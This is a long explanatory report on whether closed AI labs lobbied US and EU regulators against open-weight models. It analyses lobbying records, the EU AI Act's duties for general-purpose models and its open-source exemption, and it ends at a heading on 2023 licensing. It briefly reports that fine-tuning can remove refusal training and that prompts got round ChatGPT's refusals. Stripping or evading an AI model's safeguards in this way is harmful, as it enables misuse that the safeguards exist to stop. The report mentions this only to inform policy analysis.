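# What closed AI labs have told regulators about open-weight models

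## Open weights, closed labs and what a lobbying record can prove

Some companies that develop large AI models publish them as files that anyone can download. Others keep the files on their own servers and sell access through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Governments in the United States and Europe have spent several years writing rules for both kinds of company, and the companies have told them what those rules should be. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which sell access, have often warned these governments about the dangers of powerful models. Their critics suspect a commercial motive, because a rule strict enough to stop free downloads would remove the sellers' cheapest competition. Testing that suspicion requires finding out who asked each government for what.

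### What publishing a model allows and rules out

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The downloadable file consists mostly of these weights. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, opened a public consultation with the notice *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output. Training adjusts billions of these numbers, and the finished set holds what the model has learned. Openness comes in degrees, because a developer can publish the weights and still withhold the code and the training data.

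Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without paying the developer or sharing any information with it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. According to NTIA's notice, such models help small businesses and universities, and let outside experts scrutinise systems they could otherwise only query. But fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon, and a modest amount of further training on examples of compliance can undo the refusals. NTIA also notes that the computing power this takes keeps shrinking.

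A company that keeps its model's weights private can filter and log requests, suspend a customer or take the model down. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). Such an order could not have recalled open weights already downloaded to thousands of private machines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 post that guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to open weights, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

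Few people dispute these facts, but they disagree about how much follows from them. *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), urged officials to look at marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. By that measure, an open model that is impossible to recall can still add very little danger.

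### Which labs count as closed

A closed lab is a developer that sells access to its strongest models without publishing their weights. It may still give away weaker models, as three of the four companies do. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and of no other language model until August 2025, when it released gpt-oss in two sizes. Google sells access to Gemini and has given away a smaller family, Gemma, since February 2024. Microsoft publishes small models called Phi, resells other companies' closed models through its cloud, invested heavily in OpenAI, and owns GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software. A rule that made publishing weights legally risky would hurt one part of Microsoft's business and perhaps help another. Anthropic has no open-weight model, so such a rule would not restrict any of its own products.

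The four also do not act as a bloc. In July 2026, while US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, dozens of companies signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) listed Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the signatories and called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

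### The accusation and the rival reading

The argument that closed labs lobby against open weights out of self-interest doesn't depend on anyone lying. A lab that charges for access loses customers when a free model comes close in quality, as Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, did in July 2026 at a fraction of the cost. The lab can't ask a government to ban a competitor for being cheap, but it can truthfully point out that nobody can recall or monitor published weights, and ask for rules based on that fact. Legislators know less about the technology than the lab does and rely on it for advice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, gives this knowledge gap as one reason AI is prone to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they regulate. The lab's staff may believe everything they tell officials, but the lab's self-interest shows in its decision to press hardest,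 of all the risks AI poses, on the one whose remedy would restrict its competitors.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a version of this charge in the 2024 US consultation, and David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, repeated it in July 2026. That same month, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted the commercial premise behind it, that closed labs stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models. Amodei's post answers the charge by stating that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using them would shield American AI companies from competition but do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

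The rival reading is that the labs mostly lobbied to reduce their own duties, and that open models were a side issue. *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), a company-by-company record kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, fits this reading. It reports that Google's DeepMind lobbied EU institutions in 2022 and 2023 against classing general-purpose AI as high-risk, which would have brought stricter obligations. Two papers that take opposite positions on regulation also describe an industry with little interest in new laws. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) likens the industry's calls for more evidence before regulation to the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, says that technology firms have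 rarely lobbied in recent decades for regulatory "moats", rules that keep competitors out.

Both readings can be true of one company. In the same letter, a lab might ask for a testing requirement that open-weight developers would struggle to meet and ask Congress to exempt the lab from state laws.

The accusers have interests as well. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses that phrase for an industry's attempt to escape regulation altogether by alleging regulatory capture. Forlini found a business reason for each company that defended open weights in July 2026: Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, the software firm Replit builds its product on cheap models, and OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models a company can offer. If everyone in the argument has a commercial motive, finding one at a closed lab proves very little.

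### What researchers have found

The closest academic study of the question is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. Wei and colleagues count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Their definition includes firms getting rules weakened, so it is wider than the economist George Stigler's classic theory, in which established firms welcome strict rules, such as licences, because newcomers cannot meet them.

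Most interviewees worried about weak rules, exemptions for particular companies, or no regulation at all. Only three mentioned the use of AI policy against competitors, and two of them played it down. One said AI developers were not yet seeking regulation that would keep out competitors because their products were not yet commercially successful. The other thought legal barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees also did not think US policy was captured at the time.

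This supports the rival reading, though less firmly than the count suggests. Wei and colleagues approached nobody then working at a company that builds general-purpose models, so the interviews record what outsiders believed. The two dismissals are also less convincing now, because by July 2026 the labs had large businesses to protect, and Replit's president was telling Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". A former congressional staffer's remark has held up better. The staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, which spares them new spending and forces competitors to meet the same standard.

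When asked how firms exert influence, interviewees most often named agenda-setting, meaning control over which problems and remedies officials discuss (15 of the 17 interviews). Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10. The accusation is about agenda-setting, which leaves few documents.

Newer work is larger but addresses the question less directly. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 25 collected by experts and 75 from Reuters. They found 249 instances. The most common justification in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation, followed closely by complaints about red tape. Both are arguments for lighter rules. The coding took a good deal of judgement. Working separately, the two readers of each article agreed completely on 21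 of the 100 and had no mechanism in common on 35. They settled the differences by discussion. The list has no separate entry for seeking stricter rules on a competitor, so the study was unlikely to find much of it. Birhane and colleagues say that they do not measure how much capture occurs.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, which is not what one would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how firms capture regulators through information, and that industry has a far larger advantage in lobbying, testimony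 and the press. They did not record what each comment asked for, which is the information needed here.

### What each kind of record can prove

A published comment, letter or white paper carries a date, a company's name and the exact wording of its request. In consultations like NTIA's, comments go on the public record, generally unaltered. A submission therefore shows what a company was willing to ask for in front of its customers and competitors, but not whether the request had any effect. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

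Documents released under freedom-of-information law rank second, only because they are scarce. An email or slide deck that a company never expected to be published is the best evidence of a private request. In the United States, the law covers federal agencies but not Congress or the president's closest advisers, and agencies can black out commercial secrets. EU law covers the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. Birhane and colleagues recount how campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory have used such documents to reconstruct years of technology lobbying in Brussels.

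Sworn testimony is third. A witness who lies to Congress under oath risks prosecution, so the oath adds more weight to statements of fact than to statements of preference. An executive who tells a senator that licensing sounds sensible hasn't committed the company to anything, and a spoken answer seldom includes the thresholds and exemptions that determine who a rule would cover.

US law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to file disclosure reports every quarter. According to U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), these reports list the issues, the chambers and agencies contacted, the lobbyists' names, the money and any foreign interest. They have no line for the position taken, so two companies could lobby for and against the same bill and file identical reports. Under the filing instructions, U.S. House of Representatives' *Page Two*,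 a lobbyist who met one senator's staff enters only "Senate". A chief executive who spends less than a fifth of the quarter on lobbying does not count as a lobbyist, so the report includes the cost of a lobbying trip to Washington but not the executive's name. When a trade association does the lobbying, a member company appears in the report only if it paid more than $5,000 towards the effort that quarter and helped to direct it.

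In practice, the reports contain even less detail. The instructions require specifics, but under the computer-industry code, OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025, an *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), lists only artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and copyright. *Feeling the Elephant*, an April 2026 blog post by cainhillier on what such filings reveal, highlights a Microsoft payment of $60,000 to one lobbying firm. A single line of that report lists AI with supply chains, privacy and government surveillance, so a reader cannot tell which of these the meetings were about. Filings are more useful for showing the scale and timing of lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) draws on Anthropic's filing to report that the company spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, on export controls, cybersecurity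 and safety standards among other subjects, and that its lobbyists met officials at the White House, but the form does not record what they asked for there.

Press reports from unnamed sources are the weakest evidence, although they are often the only account of a private meeting. The reader cannot question the source, who may work for a competitor or for an official with a grudge. A report is more reliable if a second outlet confirms it through its own sources or if the company confirms it. Otherwise, it is only a reason to look for documents.

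All this limits what anyone can infer from the absence of a record. If a lab had privately urged officials to restrict open models, its filing would give the topic only as "artificial intelligence". If the meeting was in Congress, no one could get the notes through a freedom-of-information request. A journalist might hear of it, but only 3% of the Reuters articles that Birhane and colleagues coded mentioned lobbying. The public record would look much the same whether or not the meeting took place, so the lack of any mention is very weak evidence that it didn't. For example, the Future of Life Institute found no public information about any lobbying by Anthropic on the EU AI Act, which is compatible with no lobbying and with discreet lobbying of any kind. Official checks do not fill the gap, since the yearly review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, need not establish whether all lobbying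 was reported.

Silence doesn't prove a secret campaign either. The little evidence about private conduct leans towards the rival reading. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, a survey by the watchdog site AI Lab Watch's author, reports the same, though only as an impression.

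### Sorting the requests

The requests in these records fall into four kinds. A direct restriction would ban or limit the release or use of models because their weights are open. A common duty would bind open and closed models alike, though it may burden one more than the other. Amodei's call for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models is an example. Self-relief lightens the lab's own obligations, for instance by raising the threshold at which a rule applies. The fourth kind is support for open release, such as signing the letter of July 2026. One document can contain all four kinds, so each request has to be classified separately.

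Proposals that impose the same duties on every developer are hard to judge, because neutral wording can hide an unequal effect. In an invented example, a company called Northgate sells access to its model, and a competitor called Fieldstone publishes its model's weights. Northgate proposes a law requiring every developer of a model above a certain size to keep ninety days of usage records and cut off anyone who uses the model to plan an attack. The proposal never mentions open weights. Northgate already does both things, so it would pay only for some storage and legal work. Fieldstone can't see who runs its model or stop them, so it could comply only by ceasing to publish the weights, and Northgate has in effect asked for a ban on its competitor's way of doing business.

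It may also be right, because records of misuse do help to catch attackers, and Fieldstone's inability to keep them is a real drawback of its method. The fact that a proposal would burden some developers more than others isn't enough to show whether it is honest or cynical. A lab bent on suppressing open models would want a low threshold, to catch as many publishers as possible, and would resist exemptions. A lab that proposes a high threshold and spares small developers gives up some of its chance to suppress open models, though perhaps not much. In his post, Amodei welcomes proposals that leave out the less capable models of start-ups and universities, but those models were never going to take many of Anthropic's customers.

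A shrewd lab would also avoid openly calling for a ban, since that would immediately draw the accusation. The absence of direct restrictions from a company's submissions therefore counts only modestly in its favour. Its response when someone offers open developers another way to comply is better evidence. Suppose Fieldstone's allies proposed that a publisher could test its model for dangerous abilities before release instead of keeping records afterwards. If Northgate cared mainly about attacks, it would at least negotiate over how strict the tests should be, but if it wanted Fieldstone gone, it would fight the amendment however strict they were.

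## The EU AI Act: who carries the duties for general-purpose AI, and who is exempt

The negotiations over the EU's AI Act between 2021 and 2023 left an unusually good record of what the labs ask for in private. Campaigners and journalists used freedom-of-information requests to obtain letters, position papers and meeting notes that the companies had not expected to become public. Most of the lobbying in these documents concerns which company has to comply with the law when one builds a model and another uses it for something risky.

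### Why general-purpose AI did not fit

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and sorted AI by what people use it for. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and placed almost no requirements on others, such as spam filters. It attached heavy duties to "high-risk" uses, including hiring, education and law enforcement. A company selling a system for one of these would first have to put it through a conformity assessment, a check against requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023) cites an estimate that 10–15% of AI would count as high-risk.

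That scheme suits products with a specific purpose. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) recounts that the Commission's 2020 white paper judged risk by sector and intended use together. A large language model has neither, since customers can use the same model to write a birthday poem or to rank job applicants. Council minutes that Schyns quotes record the Commission's initial view that the Act needed no definition of general-purpose AI, "as only high-risk use is regulated". A company that supplied only a model, by download or through an API, would have had no duties under the Act.

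The national governments, which negotiate through the Council, disagreed about whether to keep that approach. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed some duties for providers of general-purpose systems. These were lighter than the high-risk duties, and providers would check their own compliance. The Czech government, which chaired next, wanted high-risk general-purpose AI to meet every high-risk requirement, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Taylor Wessing. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and its popularity surprised EU legislators (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, 2024). In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a text with separate duties for "foundation models", whatever the risk of their eventual use. Parliament, Council and Commission reached a deal on the final version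 in December 2023, in closed negotiations called trilogues.

### OpenAI's white paper

In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. Perrigo (2023) obtained the Commission's record of the meeting for the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. According to the record, the employees worried that the Act would class general-purpose systems and additional other systems as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees seemed afraid of overregulation but never described what good regulation would look like.

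In a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials that September, OpenAI objected to four parts of the drafts then circulating and offered an alternative for each.

| Subject | The draft | OpenAI's proposal | Outcome by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose systems | A provider could escape high-risk duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had reason to expect misuse | Let a provider escape if it rules out those uses, regularly assesses misuse and takes reasonable steps against it | Parliament dropped the idea that such systems are inherently high-risk and gave foundation models a shorter list of duties |
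| Realistic output | Systems would be high-risk if their text could pass for a person's, or if they could fake recordings of real people | Delete the clause and rely on the Act's rules about disclosing AI content | Parliament left the clause out |
| Updates | Every "substantial modification" would need a new conformity assessment | Exempt safety improvements, and reverse any that turn out to do harm | Perrigo reports none |
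| Schools and hiring | The wording might cover software that drafts job adverts or exam questions | Cover only systems with a material effect on someone's education or job prospects | Legislators added an exemption for systems that merely assist a human decision or have no material effect on it |

All four are requests for self-relief. OpenAI also welcomed a Czech proposal that would let the Commission strike uses off the high-risk list.

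The white paper does not mention open source or downloadable models. OpenAI came closest when it said it understood the concerns over "the unregulated release of general purpose AI systems". That sentence introduces the French proposal, and "release" could mean any launch, including OpenAI's own. Further on, OpenAI described how it vetted customers of GPT-3, its language model at the time. It explained that supplying the model through an API let it review sign-ups and stop repeated abuse. OpenAI did not say that models without an API are less safe or request any rule on that basis, though a reader could take the passage as a hint that they are.

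OpenAI's proposal on general-purpose systems would have affected open developers. Under the French draft, a provider lost its exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. The objection is a good one, because a provider that studies misuse gains the knowledge that disqualifies it. Publishers of open weights could hardly have kept the exemption, since everybody knows that strangers may misuse a downloadable model. OpenAI's replacement set three conditions. An open publisher could have met two of them by ruling out high-risk uses in its licence and assessing misuse before each release. The third, "reasonable mitigation measures", would have been harder to meet. A regulator who took OpenAI's customer vetting as the standard would have failed every open model, while one who accepted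 refusal training and licence terms would have passed many of them. The proposal set the same conditions for all providers and could have burdened open models more, but it was more lenient to them than the French draft.

Two campaigners read the white paper at Perrigo's request. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who thought OpenAI was using talk of public benefit to mask its financial interest. Daniel Leufer of Access Now said the message was "trust us to self-regulate". He said OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but resisted proposals to make them the legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that it had commented on the draft at the time, and that it still supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

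Chander's remark is accurate about the text but doesn't establish that OpenAI caused the changes. Google, Microsoft, several trade associations and the US government were making the same case. Perrigo also treats Parliament's text of June 2023 as final, although it was Parliament's position going into the trilogues. A similar idea to the clause on realistic output returned in March 2023, six months after the white paper, when Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk if they produced complex text without human oversight. Lobbying that year was heaviest that month, with 67 recorded meetings on AI between members of Parliament and lobbyists, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had four each.

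OpenAI met the Commission again on 31 March 2023 and demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. According to the official record, an employee stressed the importance of "learning by operating", which meant releasing a model and adjusting it as people used it. OpenAI also told officials that it could instruct a model to refuse certain requests, such as those about making dangerous substances. Perrigo notes that researchers had already got round such refusals with carefully worded prompts. His accounts of this meeting and the earlier one do not mention open models. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the most powerful models should be licensed. The same month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he later withdrew.

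### Google and Microsoft want the deployer to comply

Much of what is public about Google's and Microsoft's requests comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that published Schyns's report. The group works to reduce corporate influence in Brussels, and its commentary assumes throughout that lighter rules are worse. But it quotes the companies' papers, and it published in full the documents it obtained from the Swedish government about the trilogues. By its count, 84 of the 97 meetings senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with industry. That shows who had access to officials, but the papers are better evidence of what the companies wanted.

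In April 2022, Google vice-president Marian Croak publicly argued at a Google-sponsored conference for a clearer division of responsibility between model providers and deployers. In July, Google told the Commission in a paper quoted by Schyns that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that the Act's rules on data, human oversight and transparency would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for them. It also complained that the French draft moved the whole burden onto model providers. That autumn, Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency that it saw no need for a section on general-purpose AI, arguing that nobody can meet the high-risk requirements for a tool without knowing its purpose.

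The US government agreed with them, warning in a paper reproduced in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) that a supplier may know little about how customers use its model. The argument has some force, because a company cannot test whether its model treats job applicants fairly if it does not know that anyone is using it for hiring. It is weaker for work that only the supplier can do, such as checking the training data.

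After Parliament voted for duties on foundation models, Google and Microsoft tried to narrow them. In September 2023 Google wanted the Act to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company does not place on the market. Both opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training material. In October their positions diverged. A Microsoft paper dated 13 October proposed regulating only the most capable category of models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering such a tier, and Google called on them to reject it a few days after that.

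None of this would have hurt open-weight developers, and some of it would have helped them. The most capable models in 2023 were closed, so a law confined to the top tier would have covered Microsoft's partner OpenAI and exempted nearly every open model. A company trying to impose costs on open competitors would have wanted the law to cover less capable models too.

### What the shift would mean for a small firm

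Google's and Microsoft's customers stood to lose from the two companies' main request. Hiring is a high-risk use, so if the model's maker had no duties, a ten-person firm selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, would have to do all the compliance work itself. The firm would know exactly what its product is for but very little about the model inside it.

If the firm rents a closed model, it cannot examine the training data or the weights. It has to rely on what the seller chooses to disclose, and it is too small to negotiate the contract. The seller may also change the model after the firm has finished its assessment. OpenAI's white paper describes safety and security changes "on a frequent, ongoing basis". A change that makes the model safer overall could still alter how it ranks applicants. The firm might not be able to use the model for hiring at all, since OpenAI wrote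 in the same paper that it would not support using GPT-3 to determine who was eligible for a job.

With an open model, nobody can refuse the firm access or change the model it is using. The firm can keep one version for years and run as many tests as it can afford. Sometimes it can also search the training data, as a reporter did with the open dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion to find out why an app was sexualising pictures of women. But the publisher may be a group of volunteers with no support desk and no duty to answer questions, and the firm still has as much legal work as it would with a closed model.

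In September 2022, BSA, a software trade association founded by Microsoft, circulated a letter urging the EU to reject the rules for general-purpose AI. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign, and that the alliance advised them not to because it saw no benefit for small businesses. A start-up network whose sponsors include Google and Microsoft did sign, and argued that the duties would also fall on many European start-ups. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, proposed in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that the original provider and the company adapting the model share responsibility.

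Publishers of open models would have gained from the shift at least as much as Google. Volunteers who give a model away have no compliance staff, so duties on model providers threaten them more than they threaten a company with a legal department. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the well-known free licences, told the EU that requirements on the creators of general-purpose AI were unnecessary because the law already covered developers of high-risk systems. This was very nearly Microsoft's position, so closed labs and open-source advocates were asking for the same thing on the main question in the Act.

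### What the open-source exemption waives

They did not get it. The final Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose models but exempts open-source providers from some of them. It distinguishes a model, such as GPT-4, from a system, which is a product with a model in it, such as ChatGPT. According to an analysis by Open Future, a group that advocates open source (*A Frankenstein-like approach*, 2023), an open-source system falls outside the Act unless it is high-risk, serves a banned purpose, or comes under the disclosure rules for chatbots and generated content. The invented hiring firm's product would therefore still fall under the Act if it were open source.

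Every provider of a general-purpose AI model starts with the same four main duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. The European Commission's *Article 53* waives the first two duties if the model is open source. A checklist in Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) confirms that open-source providers must still have the copyright policy, publish the training summary, and cooperate with the authorities. A neighbouring article also exempts open-source providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

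To qualify, a publisher must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must make public the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. Some open-weight models do not meet these conditions. For example, a licence that forbids commercial use does not let people use the model freely, so on the plain words of the article, a developer that posts its weights under such a licence keeps all four duties.

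The exemption also saves open projects less work than it seems to. Open Future points out that any well-run open project produces the waived paperwork anyway, although the news site VentureBeat described the exemption as "broad" in *The EU AI Act passed, but Mistral parties on*. Open Future's analyst Paul Keller thought the exemption a mistake because it allows an open model to be less well documented than a closed one and tempts companies to adopt an open licence just to avoid the paperwork. The law entitles the hiring firm to information from the provider if it builds on a closed model, but if it builds on an exempt open model, it has only what the publisher has posted.

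These exemptions end once a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training text. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion weights trained on the same text takes about 3.6 × 10^25, so it loses the exemptions. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* states that an open-source provider above the threshold is exempt from none of its obligations.

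Providers of such models must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties apply to open and closed models alike, but some are poorly suited to open ones. A publisher that cannot see who uses its model will learn of an incident only if someone reports it, and securing a model against theft does little once anyone can download it. Testing before release, however, is no harder for an open developer than for a closed one of the same size.

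### Who asked for the exemption

GitHub claims the longest involvement. *How to get AI regulation right for open source* dates the company's work on the subject to the Act's introduction in 2021 and mentions its recommendations to Parliament for a tailored exemption. Its chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, argued in Brussels in February 2023 that open-source developers should be exempt and that the "compliance burden should fall on entities shipping products". The speech was published as *Europe's chance to be a leader in the age of AI* (2023). GitHub had its own business reasons for seeking relief for open source, but its owner, Microsoft, let it campaign openly for more than two years.

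Parliament's text of June 2023 exempted open-source components but excluded foundation models from the exemption. The following month, GitHub, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the research groups EleutherAI and LAION, Creative Commons and Open Future published a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, explaining why volunteers could not comply. A quality management system presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law, and outside auditors cost money. Only the owner of a computing cluster can log its energy use accurately, and open projects usually borrow their clusters. Providers would also have to keep documents for ten years, but EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal form.

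The coalition proposed basic duties of transparency, documentation and risk assessment for all foundation models, including open ones, with heavier duties only for those in commercial deployment or above some threshold. Open Future acknowledged that the final Act has much the same structure. That weakens any suggestion that the systemic-risk cut-off came from a closed lab, because open-source advocates had themselves proposed heavier duties for the largest models.

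Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, argued for similar distinctions. The French start-up Mistral, which published the weights of its models, went further and opposed any new rules for the models themselves. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced that November, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that governments should regulate uses instead. He compared a language model to the programming language C, which nobody regulates although people write malware in it. Mistral had remarkable access to officials for a company of its size. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), its representatives met the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act about two months after the company was founded, and its lobbyist Cédric O was a former French minister for digital affairs. France, Germany and Italy took much the same position as Mistral in the trilogues.

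In November 2023 the Spanish government, then chairing the Council, proposed abolishing the exemption for AI models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. By 28 November it was asking the other governments whether they could accept an exemption for open models without systemic risk, in a note published as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo reported for Reuters on a draft containing the exemption, which reached the press on 7 December. VentureBeat credited Mistral with the exemption's return. The timing and the pressure from the French and German governments are consistent with that, but Spain's note gives no reason for the change.

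MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* established that Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied. Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in February 2024. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi wrote that many people involved in the Act had seen the large American companies' lobbying fade towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front. If it had, that may be a scandal about transparency, but Microsoft would have been doing the opposite of campaigning against open weights. It would have used an open-weight developer to fight duties on all models, and the fight ended with an exemption for open ones.

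### Whether a closed lab tried to narrow it

No released document shows OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Anthropic asking the EU to narrow the open-source exemption. This is based on the full text of OpenAI's white paper, Perrigo's descriptions of the two Commission meeting records, and the passages from Google's and Microsoft's papers quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's reports of February and November 2023 and its article of March 2024. The group chose those passages to illustrate the weakening of the Act, so the same papers could contain lines about open source that it didn't quote. But it would have had good reason to quote any line in which Google tried to burden volunteers, and it quoted none.

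The requests to hold open models to the full rules came from the Spanish presidency and from RCG, a policy group. RCG's position paper for the trilogues proposed that the provider of a frontier model should comply with the Act whether or not it used an open-source licence. The compute threshold also fell, which hurt large open models. It was 10^26 operations in the presidency's note of 28 November and 10^25 in the deal a few days later. None of the released papers connects a lab with that change. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was the only model over the lower threshold in March 2024, so OpenAI was the first company affected.

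This evidence does not cover the trilogues themselves. Governments need not record their meetings with lobbyists, and, as Corporate Europe Observatory notes, nobody can use freedom-of-information law to find out what a member of Parliament discussed. If a lab spoke privately to a Spanish official in November 2023, there may be no record of it. In writing, labs were asking for fewer rules during those months, so a lab that privately asked for more would have been contradicting its written requests.

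### The code of practice, the guidelines and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, as *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) explains. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which became the next target of lobbying. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported findings by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code, and that the US government had written to object to it. Meta, which at the time gave away the weights of its Llama models, lobbied for lighter duties for itself, as closed developers had, and used the strongest language. In a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, it called the second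 draft "regulatory overreach".

The Commission's 2025 guidelines set out when someone who adapts an open model becomes a provider with duties of their own. According to a summary in *Navigating the AI Act*, by the consultancy BDO, the threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model, with an adjustment for models that pose systemic risk. Few small firms will come near it. If the hiring firm fine-tunes the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example on 100 million tokens, it uses about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, one fifty-thousandth of the amount that would make it a provider, though it remains responsible for its high-risk product.

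A separate code on transparency also makes some allowance for open developers. GitHub wrote in June 2026 that the code takes account of how open-source projects work and lets developers comply by telling downstream users about good practice in the documentation. GitHub recommended this approach to legislators elsewhere.

The latest change is the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an article-by-article comparison in January 2026, argued that the Commission had adopted the large technology companies' main messages, and made further allegations about lobbying by Meta and Google. The part that amends the AI Act has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according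 to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay gives anyone who sells a high-risk product more time to prepare, whether the model inside it is open or closed. That includes the hiring firm, and Google if it sells hiring software. The duties on the models themselves have applied since 2025.

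## Licences for the most capable models: what the labs asked of Congress in 2023

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most powerful AI models and be able to revoke those licences. This was much stricter than what OpenAI wanted from the EU, where it was seeking lighter duties in the same months. Of the labs' public requests that year, the licensing proposal fits the accusation best, because licences can keep newcomers out and nobody can recall published weights when a licence ends.

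### How a licence would work

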